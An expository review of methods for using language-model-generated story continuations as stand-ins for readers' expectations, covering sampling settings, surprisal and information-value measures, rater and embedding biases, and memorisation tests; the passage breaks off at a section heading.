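# Using language-model text as a stand-in for what readers expect: methods, validity and bias

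## What generated text is meant to stand in for

Researchers in marketing, literary studies and the psychology of language use text generated by language models as a stand-in for what readers expect. A reader who stops at the end of a chapter has some idea of how the story could go on, but nobody has a record of it, and writing out every continuation she considers possible would take her days. A researcher can instead give the same chapters to a language model and have it write the next chapter fifty times. Software then scores each version on some property, such as the mood of its events from 1 (sad) to 5 (happy). If the fifty versions average 3.8 and the author's actual chapter scores 1.5, the researcher concludes that the story turned darker than readers expected. *Modeling Story Expectations* (Fong, Gui and Yang, 2024) presents a framework of this kind for fiction.

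The fifty chapters came out of a program, though, and the conclusion concerns people. Whether it follows depends on what the program's output represents.

### From a prompt to a sample

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train the program on very large collections of text to produce these probabilities. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. To continue it, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so two runs from the same prompt usually give different continuations. This drawing is called sampling, and the set of texts that a model generates from one prompt is a model sample.

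A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely words. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they sum to 1. At T = 1, it draws words according to the model's own probabilities. When T is near zero, it almost always draws the most likely word, and when T is well above 1, it draws so many unlikely words that the text stops making sense. Fong and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 and used a simple prompt that told the model it was an average reader and asked for the next chapter.

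Comparing the fifty chapters with the real one requires turning each text into numbers. A single score is enough for a property such as sadness. For overall similarity, researchers often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists is then used as the distance between the two texts.

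The choice of model also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text. A post-trained model, the kind behind most public chatbots, is a base model trained further to follow instructions and please users. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models predicted human dialogue about as well as their own output, while instruction-trained models predicted their own output very well and human dialogue markedly worse. This suggests that the extra training moved them away from the way people write.

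### Writers, readers and the model

Let c be the text so far and x a possible continuation. Three probability distributions over x are in play:

- P(x | c) is what writers produce. The chapter in the published book is one draw from it.
- B(x | c) is the reader expectation: the continuations that a reader thinks likely, and how likely each one seems to her.
- M(x | c) is what the model generates, given a particular prompt and temperature.

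A researcher can sample from M as often as the budget allows. P normally yields a single draw per context, because the author wrote only one next chapter. Nobody observes B directly. *Generalized Measures of Anticipation and Responsivity in Online Language Processing* (Giulianelli, Opedal and Cotterell, 2024) treats B's counterpart for words and sentences, the "human language model", as a hypothetical construct that real models can only approximate.

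Training pulls M towards P because writers produced the training text. Basic training does not use B. The hope that M resembles B rests on an indirect argument: readers also form their expectations by reading what writers produce, so a program trained on enough text and a person who has read enough should end up with similar expectations.

Even where that works, the resemblance extends only to the features that somebody has measured. The researcher compares the average of a feature, such as the happiness score, over the model sample with the average that readers expect. If the two averages agree, M and B may still differ in almost every other way. For example, readers might think a wedding and a funeral equally likely, while the model writes fifty uneventful afternoons. Both average out at the middle of the happiness scale. The model sample would be a fair stand-in for the expected mood of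 the next chapter but a very poor one for its plot or for how unsure the readers are.

A researcher without human answers can check M against the real chapters instead. This check takes many books, computes the model's average for the next chapter of each, and measures how well those averages predict the scores of the actual chapters. It therefore compares M with P. It bears on B only if people's beliefs match, on average, the process that generates the outcomes, or B = P. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Fong and colleagues state it openly when they use the check. Without it, the check can go wrong in both directions. If readers of a genre keep hoping for reconciliations and its authors keep writing break-ups, a model that captured the readers perfectly would fail, while a model that captured the authors would pass despite misrepresenting the readers.

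There is evidence that B and P differ for single words. In *Cloze but no cigar*, Smith and Levy (2011) gave 134 students the first four words of 300 sentences and asked them to continue. The share of people who supply a given word is its cloze probability. Smith and Levy compared these shares with counts from a trillion words of web text. After "In the winter and", the next word was "spring" 66% of the time in the web text and 40% of the time among the students, while "summer" followed 4.2% of the time in the web text and 32% among the students. Across all the sentences, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.52.

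One explanation is that guessing games make people answer oddly, and that their expectations while reading are closer to the web counts. Smith and Levy tested this by timing 38 other students as they read sentences containing the words. Cloze probability predicted reading times even after controlling for the web counts, but the web counts did not improve the prediction once cloze probability was included. At least some of the students' "errors" therefore seem to reflect what readers expect. The result is provisional because the effect of cloze probability was not significant when the analysis included a full set of controls and used counts from books instead of web text.

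Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that two decades of reading research conflated P and B. Researchers assumed that a model that predicted text better would also predict readers better. This held at first, but as models grew larger, their fit to reading times worsened even as their predictions of text kept improving. Cotterell thinks this refutes the assumption, but concedes that the largest models may not have reached P and that a different corpus, such as recorded conversation, might give better results.

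Cotterell's other point concerns a tempting remedy, which is to pick whichever model fits the readers. Let d(w | c) be any measure of how hard word w is to read after context c. Define a model by

q(w | c) = exp(−d(w | c)) / Z(c),

where Z(c) makes the probabilities sum to one. Then −log q(w | c) equals d(w | c) plus a term that depends only on the context. So for practically any pattern of reading difficulty there is some model that reproduces it exactly, and the existence of a model that fits is no evidence of anything. The same warning applies to anyone who tries out prompts, temperatures and models until the sample agrees with a set of human answers. The agreement counts for something only on answers that played no part in the choice.

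### In what sense the texts are counterfactual

A generated chapter that could have taken the real one's place is a synthetic counterfactual. "Counterfactual" here loosely means text that could plausibly have appeared, as it does in studies that compare a model's COVID-19 news with the real coverage.

In the theory of causation, a counterfactual has a stricter meaning, which is the outcome in the very same case if one thing had been different. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, a 2024 paper, gives a procedure that meets this standard for a model's own output. A program can draw each word at random by adding a random number to the log-probability of every candidate word and choosing the word with the highest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation* keeps those random numbers fixed while altering the model, so any change in the sentence comes from the alteration and not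 from chance. The fifty chapters don't meet this standard, because each has its own random draws, nobody has intervened on anything, and each differs from the real chapter in hundreds of ways. They can support the claim that the real chapter is sadder than the alternatives, but not that it is sadder because the author killed off the aunt.

Changing one detail in a prompt does not make a controlled experiment either, because the model may also change details that the prompt leaves blank. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had a model play a shopper and varied the price of 40 grocery products. When they raised the stated price and asked the model to fill in missing details, it also raised the price that the shopper had supposedly paid last time and the price of the competing product. These prices do move together in real shops, so the model's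 guesses were reasonable, but an experimenter who wants to measure the effect of one price needs the others to stay fixed. Simulated purchases rose and then fell as the price increased, while about a thousand human respondents bought less as prices rose. Telling the model how the experiment varied the price improved the results for all the models that Gui and Toubia tested. Similarly, changing the detective in a story prompt from a man to a woman may also change the period, the city and the tone of the chapters that the model writes.

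### Whose expectation, and of what

So far B has belonged to "the reader", as it does in most studies. Smith and Levy note that researchers conventionally ignore differences between people, and Fong and colleagues model a representative reader. But an average may not describe any individual reader. If half of a book club is certain that the couple will marry and the other half is certain that they will part, the pooled expectation is fifty-fifty, although no member is in doubt. Similarly, a cloze probability of 40% for "spring" could mean that every student leaned towards "spring" to that degree, or that two students in five never considered another word.

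The ambiguity has an exact form. Pool the expectations of many readers with equal weight, and for any feature f

variance in the pool = average variance within a reader + variance between the readers' averages.

The left-hand side is the spread of the pooled expectation, and the terms on the right are the doubt within individual readers and the disagreement between them. A model sample also has a spread, but the fifty texts have no labels for separating doubt from disagreement, and a prompt for "an average reader" does not specify which of the two the model should reproduce.

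Expectation also differs from opinion and from liking. A reader can be sure that a dog in the story will die and hate the idea. Much of the evidence about models as substitutes for people concerns opinions, and it carries over only by analogy, because a survey respondent reports her own view while a reader predicts what will happen in somebody else's book. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 survey questions on economic matters. Base models came closer than post-trained models to the human distribution when answering as individual respondents, but post-trained models were generally better when asked to state the distribution outright. That is a useful hint for choosing between generating continuations and asking a model for probabilities.

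### Unexpected and surprising

A reader anticipates the next chapter before she turns the page and responds to it as she reads. Giulianelli and colleagues draw the same distinction between measures. An anticipatory measure, such as the spread of the model sample, needs only the text so far, while a responsive measure, such as the distance between the real chapter and the sample, also needs the real chapter. That distance measures how unexpected the chapter is under M, although many researchers would like to read it as the reader's surprise.

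Underwood (2024), in *can language models predict the next twist in a story*, pointed out that literary scholars had been measuring surprise by changes in a story's wording without knowing how closely such changes track what readers feel, and proposed language models as a new approach. *Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses* (2025) reported that, in two stories, the embedding distance between predicted and actual text rose and fell with people's ratings of surprise.

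Experiments on people show that surprise depends on more than whether an event was predicted. In *Expecting a Surprise?* (2005), Grimes-Maguire and Keane had 36 people read short stories in which only the second sentence varied. In one story John is drinking coffee, he later sneezes, and the coffee spills over the carpet. In the second sentence, the cup is balanced on the armchair, John puts the cup down, or he starts reading the paper. Across stories of these three types, readers rated their surprise at the final event at 2.8, 3.8 and 4.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also read the last sentence faster when the cup had been balanced on the armchair, which suggests that they had predicted the spill. Reading times did not reliably differ between the other two versions, so readers had apparently predicted the spill in neither, yet they found it more surprising when John had started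 reading the paper. Grimes-Maguire and Keane conclude that expected events are unsurprising, while unexpected events differ in how surprising they are. They suggest that people judge surprise after the event, by searching what they remember of the story for anything that made it possible. Readers who remember that John put the cup down can partly explain the spill, but his reading the paper gives them no explanation.

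Asking for something unexpected does not solve the problem. Quinn, Campbell and Keane (2019), in *The Expected Unexpected & Unexpected Unexpected*, told 127 people about everyday plans, such as a woman's trip to a clothes shop, and asked them to think of something unexpected. Most answers were familiar mishaps, such as the woman losing her money or the shop being shut. Of 2,540 answers, 1,891 reused objects already in the scenario. People evidently have expectations about the unexpected, so a prompt that asks for a twist may produce a stock one.

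The search for an explanation afterwards is central to mysteries. Bissell, Paulin and Piper (2025) studied it in *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models*. They cut 30 amateur mystery stories just before the solution and collected four endings for each, the author's own and three from language models. Four students rated every ending on six criteria, using five-point scales, and picked the most surprising ending to each story. The odds ratio in the table is the factor by which one extra point on a criterion multiplied an ending's odds of being picked.

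| Criterion | What a high rating means | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Initiatory | The ending reveals an earlier event that caused the puzzle | 1.42 |
| Post-dictable | In hindsight everything is explained, without loose ends or contradictions | 1.33 |
| Important | The events matter to the protagonist | 1.30 (not significant) |
| Immutability violation | The ending contradicts a fixed fact of the story's world | 1.05 (not significant) |
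| Valence | The events are good for the protagonist | 0.77 |
| Predictable | A typical reader could have foreseen the ending | 0.61 |

Predictability had the largest effect, which is encouraging for the sampling method. Each extra point of predictability cut an ending's odds of being chosen by 39% (the paper's text gives 60%, which does not match its odds ratio). But whether an ending made sense in hindsight had a separate effect. In one story the protagonist finds a crumpled letter addressed to them, and the winning ending reveals that they wrote it themselves and threw it away years before. In another, a model's ending reveals that a murdered double agent is alive and is an old acquaintance of the hero, though nothing earlier in the story prepares for either fact. Both endings could be equally far from a model sample, but only the letter ending makes sense of what came before. The evidence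 is modest because the study used four raters and one genre, and the same people supplied both the ratings and the choices. The paper also calls the choices "preferences", although the students were choosing the most surprising ending, which need not be the one they liked best.

*Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) shows formally that an ending cannot be both surprising and coherent for a single model of a reader. Roughly, if the clues point to the culprit, a reader who weighs them properly already expects the solution. The paper therefore uses two theoretical readers, one whom the ending surprises and one who follows the clues as a brilliant detective would. Fifty continuations sampled at the chapter's end can at best represent the first reader before the surprise, because judging whether the ending was fair requires having read it.

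## Producing the alternatives and measuring how far a text departs from them

A model sample stands in for a reader at one point in the text, so the first step is to choose that point. Fong and colleagues chose the end of each chapter, which suited their main data, stories from an online platform where writers post one chapter at a time. In a conversation the natural point is the end of a speaker's turn, and in a reading experiment it may be after every word. The prompt should contain only what the reader has read so far. Fong and colleagues deleted authors' notes at the ends of chapters, a sensible precaution because such notes can reveal what is coming. When the preceding text exceeded 90,000 words, they dropped the earliest part. The model must also not know the rest of the book from its training, which is harder to ensure.

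### Settings for the sample

The prompt that Fong and colleagues used is barely two lines long, and they present it as a baseline to improve on. Keeping it short is useful because each further instruction (be vivid, keep the reader guessing) shifts the sample toward something the researcher chose, which may not match what readers expect. But "an average reader" doesn't specify who reads the book. Fans of romance presumably expect something different from a romance than newcomers do, and Fong and colleagues suggest describing such readers in the prompt once there are survey answers to test whether the description helps. Every text in a study needs the same prompt, or differences between prompts will be mistaken for differences between texts.

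Temperatures below 1 give tidier prose and less variety. If three candidate words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the same adjustment applies to every later word. The researcher's choice of temperature therefore partly determines the spread of a sample. Distances between a real text and the sample seem less sensitive to such choices. Giulianelli, Wallbridge and Fernández (2023), in *Information Value*, tried eleven ways of sampling, including temperatures of 0.75 and 1.25 and methods that discard unlikely words, and found no significant effect on how well these distances predicted human responses.

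How many continuations are enough depends on the feature. Fong and colleagues work it out with a reliability ratio,

ρ(N) = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within / N),

where N is the number of continuations per chapter, σ²_between is the variance of the true expected scores from one chapter to the next, and σ²_within is the average variance among the continuations of a single chapter. The ratio is the share of the differences between chapters that is signal and not sampling noise. It also has a practical meaning: if a researcher uses the sample means to predict something else, such as readers' votes, the estimated slope shrinks by roughly the factor ρ.

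In a pilot with 100 continuations for each of about 367 chapters, 50 continuations gave a reliability of about 0.99 for valence (how positive the text is) and about 0.90 for circuitousness (how roundabout a path the text takes between ideas). The formula implies that ten continuations would have given about 0.95 for valence but only 0.64 for circuitousness, so a study of valence can use far fewer continuations. For measures at the level of words and short phrases, Giulianelli and colleagues (2024), in their work on anticipatory and responsive measures, found that 32 samples already gave stable estimates in most cases and that 32 to 128 gave the best balance between stability and computing time. A larger sample describes the model's output more precisely but does not make that output a better match for what readers expect.

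### From texts to numbers

The next step is to score each continuation and the real text in the same way. Fong and colleagues had a language model rate each chapter from 1 to 5, in whole numbers, for valence and for arousal, meaning how calm or intense the chapter is. They set the temperature to zero because, unlike the continuations, the ratings should not vary. The model also rated eleven other features, including tension, curiosity and social conflict, using a written description of every point on the scale. For a third group of features, which needed no rater, software cut each chapter into 20 segments of equal length, computed an embedding for each, and measured how fast and how directly the text moved from one to the next.

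Ratings are easy for an editor to understand, and she can act on a finding such as "less tense than readers expected", but they cover only what someone thought to ask about. An embedding of the whole chapter reflects a bit of everything, but its 3,072 numbers (in the version that Fong and colleagues used) have no labels, and 200 chapters are too few to estimate 3,072 separate effects. Fong and colleagues therefore compressed the embeddings with principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few that keep as much of the variation as possible. They kept five components for the chapters in their survey and three for those from the platform. In the survey, the expected values of these components did not help to predict readers' interest, perhaps because the survey was small, but they did improve predictions on the platform.

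### Summarising the sample and comparing the real text

Let z₁, …, z_N be the scores of the N continuations on some feature, and z the score of the real text. Then

- sample mean: m = (z₁ + … + z_N) / N
- sample variance: s² = [(z₁ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²] / (N − 1)
- deviation of the real text: D = z − m

The mean stands in for what readers expect and the variance for how unsure they are. Dividing by N − 1 instead of N corrects for the scores always lying a little closer to their own mean than to the true one. The sign of the deviation matters when studying slant but can be dropped when studying surprise, since a chapter can be unexpectedly happy or sad.

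Suppose a model writes five versions of the next chapter, and their ratings for positive emotion are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 3. The mean is 15/5 = 3. The squared distances from the mean are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the variance is 2/4 = 0.5 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 0.71. The real chapter is rated 1, which is 2 points, or about 2.8 standard deviations, below the mean.

That result is less decisive than it looks. If the real chapter were a sixth draw from the same model, it could be the lowest of the six as often as one time in six. With 50 continuations, that falls to one in 51. The standard deviation also measures variation in the model's samples, not in readers' expectations. Because model samples tend to vary too little, dividing by it exaggerates how unusual the real chapter is. It is safer to report the 2-point difference alongside the 2.8 standard deviations.

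The deviation also shares the weakness of all averages. If four continuations are rated 1, 1, 5 and 5 and the real chapter is an uneventful 3, the deviation is zero, although the real chapter resembles none of the alternatives. Information value avoids this by measuring the distance to each alternative before averaging. For a real continuation y after context c, with sampled alternatives a₁, …, a_N and a distance d,

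I(y | c) = [d(y, a₁) + … + d(y, a_N)] / N.

If distance is measured as the difference in ratings, the uneventful chapter has an information value of 2. The sad chapter in the first example has the same value, with distances of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2 from the five versions.

An average distance needs something to compare it with, because in an open situation any continuation is far from most others. One yardstick is the average distance between the sampled alternatives themselves, which Giulianelli and colleagues use as an anticipatory measure. In the first example it is 0.8, so the real chapter lies two and a half times as far from the alternatives as they lie from one another. Another comes from the 2023 paper, in which Giulianelli and colleagues also sampled alternatives without any context and subtracted:

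C(y; c) = I(y) − I(y | c).

A positive result means that the continuation was more predictable with the context than without it. They also tried replacing the average with the minimum, the distance to the closest alternative. The minimum suits cases where several quite different continuations are acceptable and a text needs to match only one.

### Word probabilities, continuations or stated percentages

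Generating continuations is the most laborious of three ways to get expectations from a model. The quickest is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of the real text. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability given everything before it, so in base 2, a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. One pass through the text gives a value for every word, without any sampling noise.

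A language model assigns probabilities to wordings rather than to the events they describe. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 to a character accepting an invitation, split equally among eight ways of saying yes. Each wording has a probability of 1/8, so whichever one appears has 3 bits of surprisal, even though the acceptance itself was certain. Over a chapter of 2,000 words, such choices add up to thousands of bits, which makes a plot twist hard to detect.

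Continuations avoid this problem because eight ways of saying yes can receive the same score, or nearly the same embedding. Researchers can also measure several features of the same continuations, for example to check whether the sadder versions are also tenser, and can return months later to measure a feature nobody had thought of. Writers can read the continuations themselves. The drawback is the amount of text required. Fong and colleagues needed 50 continuations for each of the 8,399 chapters from the platform, or about 420,000 generated chapters, and a rater had to score every one.

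In direct elicitation, the researcher asks the model for the probabilities. Fong and colleagues had it state five percentages for each feature of the next chapter, one per point on the scale, adding up to 100. This takes one short answer per chapter, in the same form as survey answers. In their data, it came closer than generation to what readers said they expected, while generation came closer to what authors wrote. But the researcher has to name the features beforehand, and the number of percentages grows quickly when features are combined. Valence and arousal together need 25, and the other eleven features together would need 5¹¹, or nearly 49 million.

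A percentage that a model writes down is also just more generated text, and it need not match the probabilities inside the model. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, goes around the written answer. The prompt poses a rating question and ends just before the number, and the researcher reads off the probability of each point on the scale. With p₁, …, p_K as the probabilities of the K points, rescaled to sum to one, the entropy

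H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

then measures the model's uncertainty: zero if one point has all the probability, and highest if all are equally likely. Katz applied this to classification, such as spotting figurative language or causal claims, where entropy tended to be higher for the ambiguous items. Nothing in those tasks involved predicting a story, so a researcher who wants the expected mood of a next chapter would have to test the method afresh. Competition between wordings also returns in miniature, because "4", "four" and a "4" with a space before it are separate strings that divide the probability among them. Katz's answer is to fix the format of the prompt and check that other formats give similar results.

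### How information value fared against surprisal

Giulianelli and colleagues tested information value on five sets of human data. In two of these, people read a few turns of a conversation, from recorded phone calls (Switchboard) or written dialogues (DailyDialog), and rated how plausible a proposed next turn was. In the third, CLASP, people judged the acceptability of Wikipedia sentences, some of which a program had translated into another language and back. The last two contain reading times, measured by tracking eye movements in Provo and by having people press a key to reveal each new word in Brown.

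The team generated 1.3 million alternatives with small models such as GPT-2 and computed three kinds of distance. Lexical distance is the share of words and short word sequences that two texts do not have in common. Syntactic distance applies the same calculation to parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), and semantic distance is the distance between sentence embeddings. The table gives rank correlations with the human responses for the best version of each measure. A good measure should correlate negatively with the judgements, because unexpected turns seem less plausible, and positively with reading times.

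| Data | Human response | Information value | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | Plausibility of the next turn | −0.70 (semantic) | −0.51 |
| DailyDialog | Plausibility of the next turn | −0.58 (semantic) | −0.46 |
| CLASP | Acceptability of a sentence | −0.23 (syntactic) | −0.56 |
| Provo | Reading time, eye movements | 0.42 (syntactic) | 0.50 |
| Brown | Reading time, key presses | 0.22 (lexical) | 0.22 |

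Information value did clearly better than surprisal on dialogue, clearly worse on the translated sentences, and the same or worse on reading times. It did worse on the translations because translating a sentence back and forth damages its grammar but leaves its topic unchanged, and a clumsy word immediately lowers the sentence's probability while hardly moving the sentence away from its alternatives. The two measures overlap only in part. On Provo, adding all three kinds of information value to surprisal improved the fit of a statistical model of reading times by 58% over surprisal alone.

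The result on dialogue matters most for stories, but it needs two qualifications. First, the figures for the semantic measure are the best among hundreds of combinations of model, sampling method and sample size, chosen using the same data they describe. The surprisal figures are also the best of several versions, but the semantic measure on Switchboard ranged from about −0.4 to −0.7 across models and sampling methods, and the weak end of that range is weaker than the best surprisal result. Second, of the ten candidate turns for each conversation, one was the real reply and nine came at random from elsewhere in the corpus, so most of the nine must have been on another subject. An embedding distance that can pick out an irrelevant reply may still be poor at ranking several sensible ones, and a study of chapters has to compare sensible alternatives.

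The method has firmer support from a check in which Giulianelli and colleagues repeated the analysis with alternatives generated from no context or from the wrong conversation. On DailyDialog, the semantic measure improved the fit by 30.4 units of log-likelihood with the right context, but by only 2.9 with a wrong one and 1.4 with none. The measure therefore reflected what the conversation had led people to expect. In the same check on Provo, surprisal computed from the wrong preceding text predicted reading times slightly better than surprisal computed from the right text (39.0 against 35.8). Much of surprisal's success there may have come from how rare the words were in general, since the analysis controlled only for the number of words that readers had fixated.

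### Later results on reading

Surprisal treats every word other than the predicted one as equally wrong. Meister, Giulianelli and Pimentel (2024), in *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory*, give partial credit instead. Let z(w, w′) be the similarity of two words, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for equivalent. The similarity-adjusted surprisal of word w is

h_z(w) = −log Σ z(w, w′) p(w′ | c),

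with the sum over all words w′ in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "the BBC wants to change its viewers'" a model gives "habits" a probability of 0.5 and "customs" 0.01. The ordinary surprisal of "customs" is 6.6 bits. If its similarity to "habits" is 0.8 and other words contribute nothing, the sum is 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.41, and the adjusted surprisal is only 1.3 bits.

The formula also connects the two older measures. If similarity is one minus distance, the sum equals one minus the information value of the word, so h_z = −log(1 − I), and h_z and I always rank words in the same order. If only identical words count as similar, h_z is ordinary surprisal.

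Meister and colleagues added the new measure to models of reading time that already included surprisal. With similarities computed from word embeddings, it improved predictions on two corpora of long texts, Natural Stories and Dundee, but not on Brown or on Provo, whose passages average 50 words. They suggest that similarity in meaning matters more when readers have a wider discourse to build expectations on. That would make the measure more useful for chapters, but the four corpora also differ in style and topic, so the results cannot establish this explanation.

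The best measure depends on what is being predicted. Giulianelli and colleagues (2024) compared measures on 1,726 words from English novels and found that the model's plain probability for a word best predicted its cloze probability, while surprisal best predicted reading times and ratings of predictability. Information value best predicted the N400, a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and is thought to reflect how well the word's meaning fits the context.

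*Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to eye movements in English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish. For the total time readers spent on a word, surprisal reduced prediction error more than information value did in all six data sets. For the first glance at a word, information value reduced it more in four of the six, but none of those gains over a simple baseline met the study's strict test of significance. The results also depended on which layer of the model (stage of its computation) the embeddings came from, and the paper reports results for the best of 24 layers.

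Researchers must also choose how far ahead to sample. *Incremental Alternative Sampling as a Lens into the Temporal and Representational Resolution* (2026) introduces a measure comparing the alternatives sampled before a word with those sampled after it. Giulianelli (2026), in *Generalised measures of predictive uncertainty in online language processing*, illustrates it with a sentence that begins "She took his hand and". Before the next word, the alternatives include "shook it" and "kissed it fervently". After "kissed", they include "it fervently" and "his palm". The average distance between the two sets indicates how much the word changed what could follow.

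According to linglib's *Giulianelli, Wallbridge, Cotterell & Fernández (2026)*, a third-party summary of the study, looking one word ahead worked best for predicting most responses to isolated sentences, and looking two words ahead worked best for the N400. In stories of about a thousand words, looking further ahead kept improving predictions of reading time, up to seven words. The full version of the measure predicted most responses better than surprisal did, but it combines every horizon from one to ten words with every layer of the model, while surprisal is a single number.

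These tests show that distance from sampled alternatives tracks something in human readers, but they all used small models, and the longest horizon was ten words. Experiments with chapters are needed to find out whether distance from fifty sampled chapters does the same.

### Errors from embeddings and automatic ratings

An embedding responds to style as well as to plot, and in this procedure style always differs in the same direction, because one model wrote all the alternatives and a human author wrote the real text. As an idealisation, let plot and style occupy separate parts of the embedding. Then

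distance² = (plot difference)² + (style difference)².

If the style difference is 3 and the plot difference 1, the distance is 3.16. Doubling the plot difference to 2 raises the distance by only 14%, to 3.61. A chapter with a startling event can therefore be only slightly farther from the sample than one that differs mainly in the author's usual style. Comparing chapters of the same book with one another helps, since the author's style is roughly constant across them. Another option is to have one program write plot summaries of equal length for the real chapter and the alternatives, and then compute distances between the summaries. The summaries may leave out details that readers would have noticed, so a few need checking by hand.

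A similar problem arises with single words. Meister and colleagues found that embeddings computed without context predicted reading times better than embeddings computed in context. This may be because readers process meaning shallowly as they go. But the researchers caution that an embedding computed in context also contains information about the rest of the sentence that is unrelated to the word, so the result could equally come from how the embeddings are built.

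Automatic ratings can fail in a different way, when the same model writes the texts and rates them. In the survey by Fong and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the second chapters that people read, wrote the continuations and rated the emotion in both. If the model writes and rates emotional intensity in an unusual way, this affects all three steps, and the "real" chapters will resemble the sampled continuations more than a human author's chapters would. Their platform study is less exposed to this problem because people posted the stories there, and different models wrote the continuations and rated the chapters.

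Using the same rater for real and generated text does remove some errors. Let e_real be the rater's average error on real chapters and e_gen its average error on generated ones. Then

measured deviation = true deviation + (e_real − e_gen).

A rater biases the comparison if it treats real and generated text differently, for example by scoring smooth machine prose as more positive. An error that affects both equally, such as rating everything half a point too cheerful, cancels out. For the eleven narrative features, Fong and colleagues presented real and generated chapters in an identical format to keep the model from telling them apart. This removes clues in the layout, but the prose may still reveal a chapter's origin.

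The remedy is to have people rate a random mixture of real and generated chapters without knowing which is which. Suppose their ratings match the model's on the real chapters but are half a point lower on the generated ones. In the example with five chapters, the corrected mean would be 2.5, and the real chapter would depart from it by 1.5 points instead of 2.

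## Keeping the model from knowing more than the reader

A carefully scored sample still misrepresents readers if the model that wrote it has information they lack. Suppose a novel introduces a doctor whose wife drowned years ago, and in chapter 12 she walks into his surgery. Hardly any reader expects this. A model that continues the story from the end of chapter 11 may nevertheless bring her back, for any of these reasons:

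- The training data contained the novel, perhaps in many copies, and the model can reproduce the scene.
- The training data contained reviews, or a sequel in which the couple live together. The model cannot quote chapter 12, but its continuations keep the wife alive.
- The novel follows a real case, and the training data includes reports of how the case ended.
- Chapter 2 mentions in half a sentence that nobody found the body. Readers have forgotten this, while the model still has the sentence in its prompt.

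Each of these makes the twist look expected. Let m be the average score of the continuations that an ignorant model would write, and z the score of the real chapter. If a share λ of the continuations follow the real plot and also score z, the measured deviation is

z − [(1 − λ)m + λz] = (1 − λ)(z − m).

With m = 3.8, z = 1 and λ = 0.4, a deviation of 2.8 points shrinks to 1.7. The leak also increases the variance of the sample, because it mixes two kinds of chapter. If the ignorant continuations have a variance of 0.5, the real chapter moves from 4.0 standard deviations below the mean to 1.1, which makes confident readers appear to have been unsure.

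### Testing for a memorised book

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) introduced a test called the name cloze. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, blanked out the name and asked the model to supply it. The passage alone gives almost no clue to the name. One of the researchers tried the task and got every answer wrong, and always guessing "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time.

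The test covered 571 works of fiction, with 100 passages from each. GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter book. It averaged 23.5% for science fiction and fantasy but 2.9% for romance. A study that used such a model to compare genres could therefore find romance more surprising just because the model had memorised less of it. The models' wrong answers were also more often names from books they had memorised, so famous novels can affect the continuations a model produces for obscure ones.

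Later tests extend the idea. *OWL* (2025) also asks the model to identify the book a passage comes from, and finds the same contrast between famous and less prominent titles. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) tests the model on any words that are hard to guess, and counts a passage as memorised only if the model recovers at least two of them, to rule out a single lucky guess.

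If a model's word probabilities are available, a researcher can check a whole book for memorised passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave a model 50 tokens from a book, computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, moved ten characters forward and repeated this to the end of the book. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%. That threshold is stricter than it sounds, since even a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 90% would produce the whole passage only 0.5% of the time. Most of the 14 models had not memorised most of the 200 books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book and *1984* almost entirely.

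These tests detect exact wording, but a model can learn a plot without memorizing the text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that commercial models often reproduced a book's plot elements, themes and character names in text that did not match its wording. A study of twists should therefore test for the twist itself. The researcher can give the model the title and author and ask what happens in chapter 12, then give it the first eleven chapters, with the title removed and the names changed, and ask it to predict what happens next. If only the first answer includes the wife's return, the model has learned the plot from somewhere. If her return appears only in the second, the clues or the conventions of the genre probably gave it away, and readers may have noticed them too.

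### Texts newer than the model

It is safer to use texts that appeared after the model's training ended. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models playing fictional characters, used 20 short stories from 2026 magazines and 20 unpublished scripts, and kept only texts that none of its six models could continue or fill in the names for.

Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that this date is meant to tell users when answers may be out of date, and that a model's knowledge can run a few months past it. The model's release date is a safe limit, provided web search is off and the developer has not since added newer information to the standing instructions sent with every prompt. For the text, the relevant date is when its contents first became public, which for a novel serialised online or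 reviewed in advance may be long before the book went on sale.

This approach leaves few texts to use with the newest models and rules out older events unless an older model is good enough. For example, researchers who simulated COVID-19 news used GPT-2, which was released in 2019.

### Telling a model to forget

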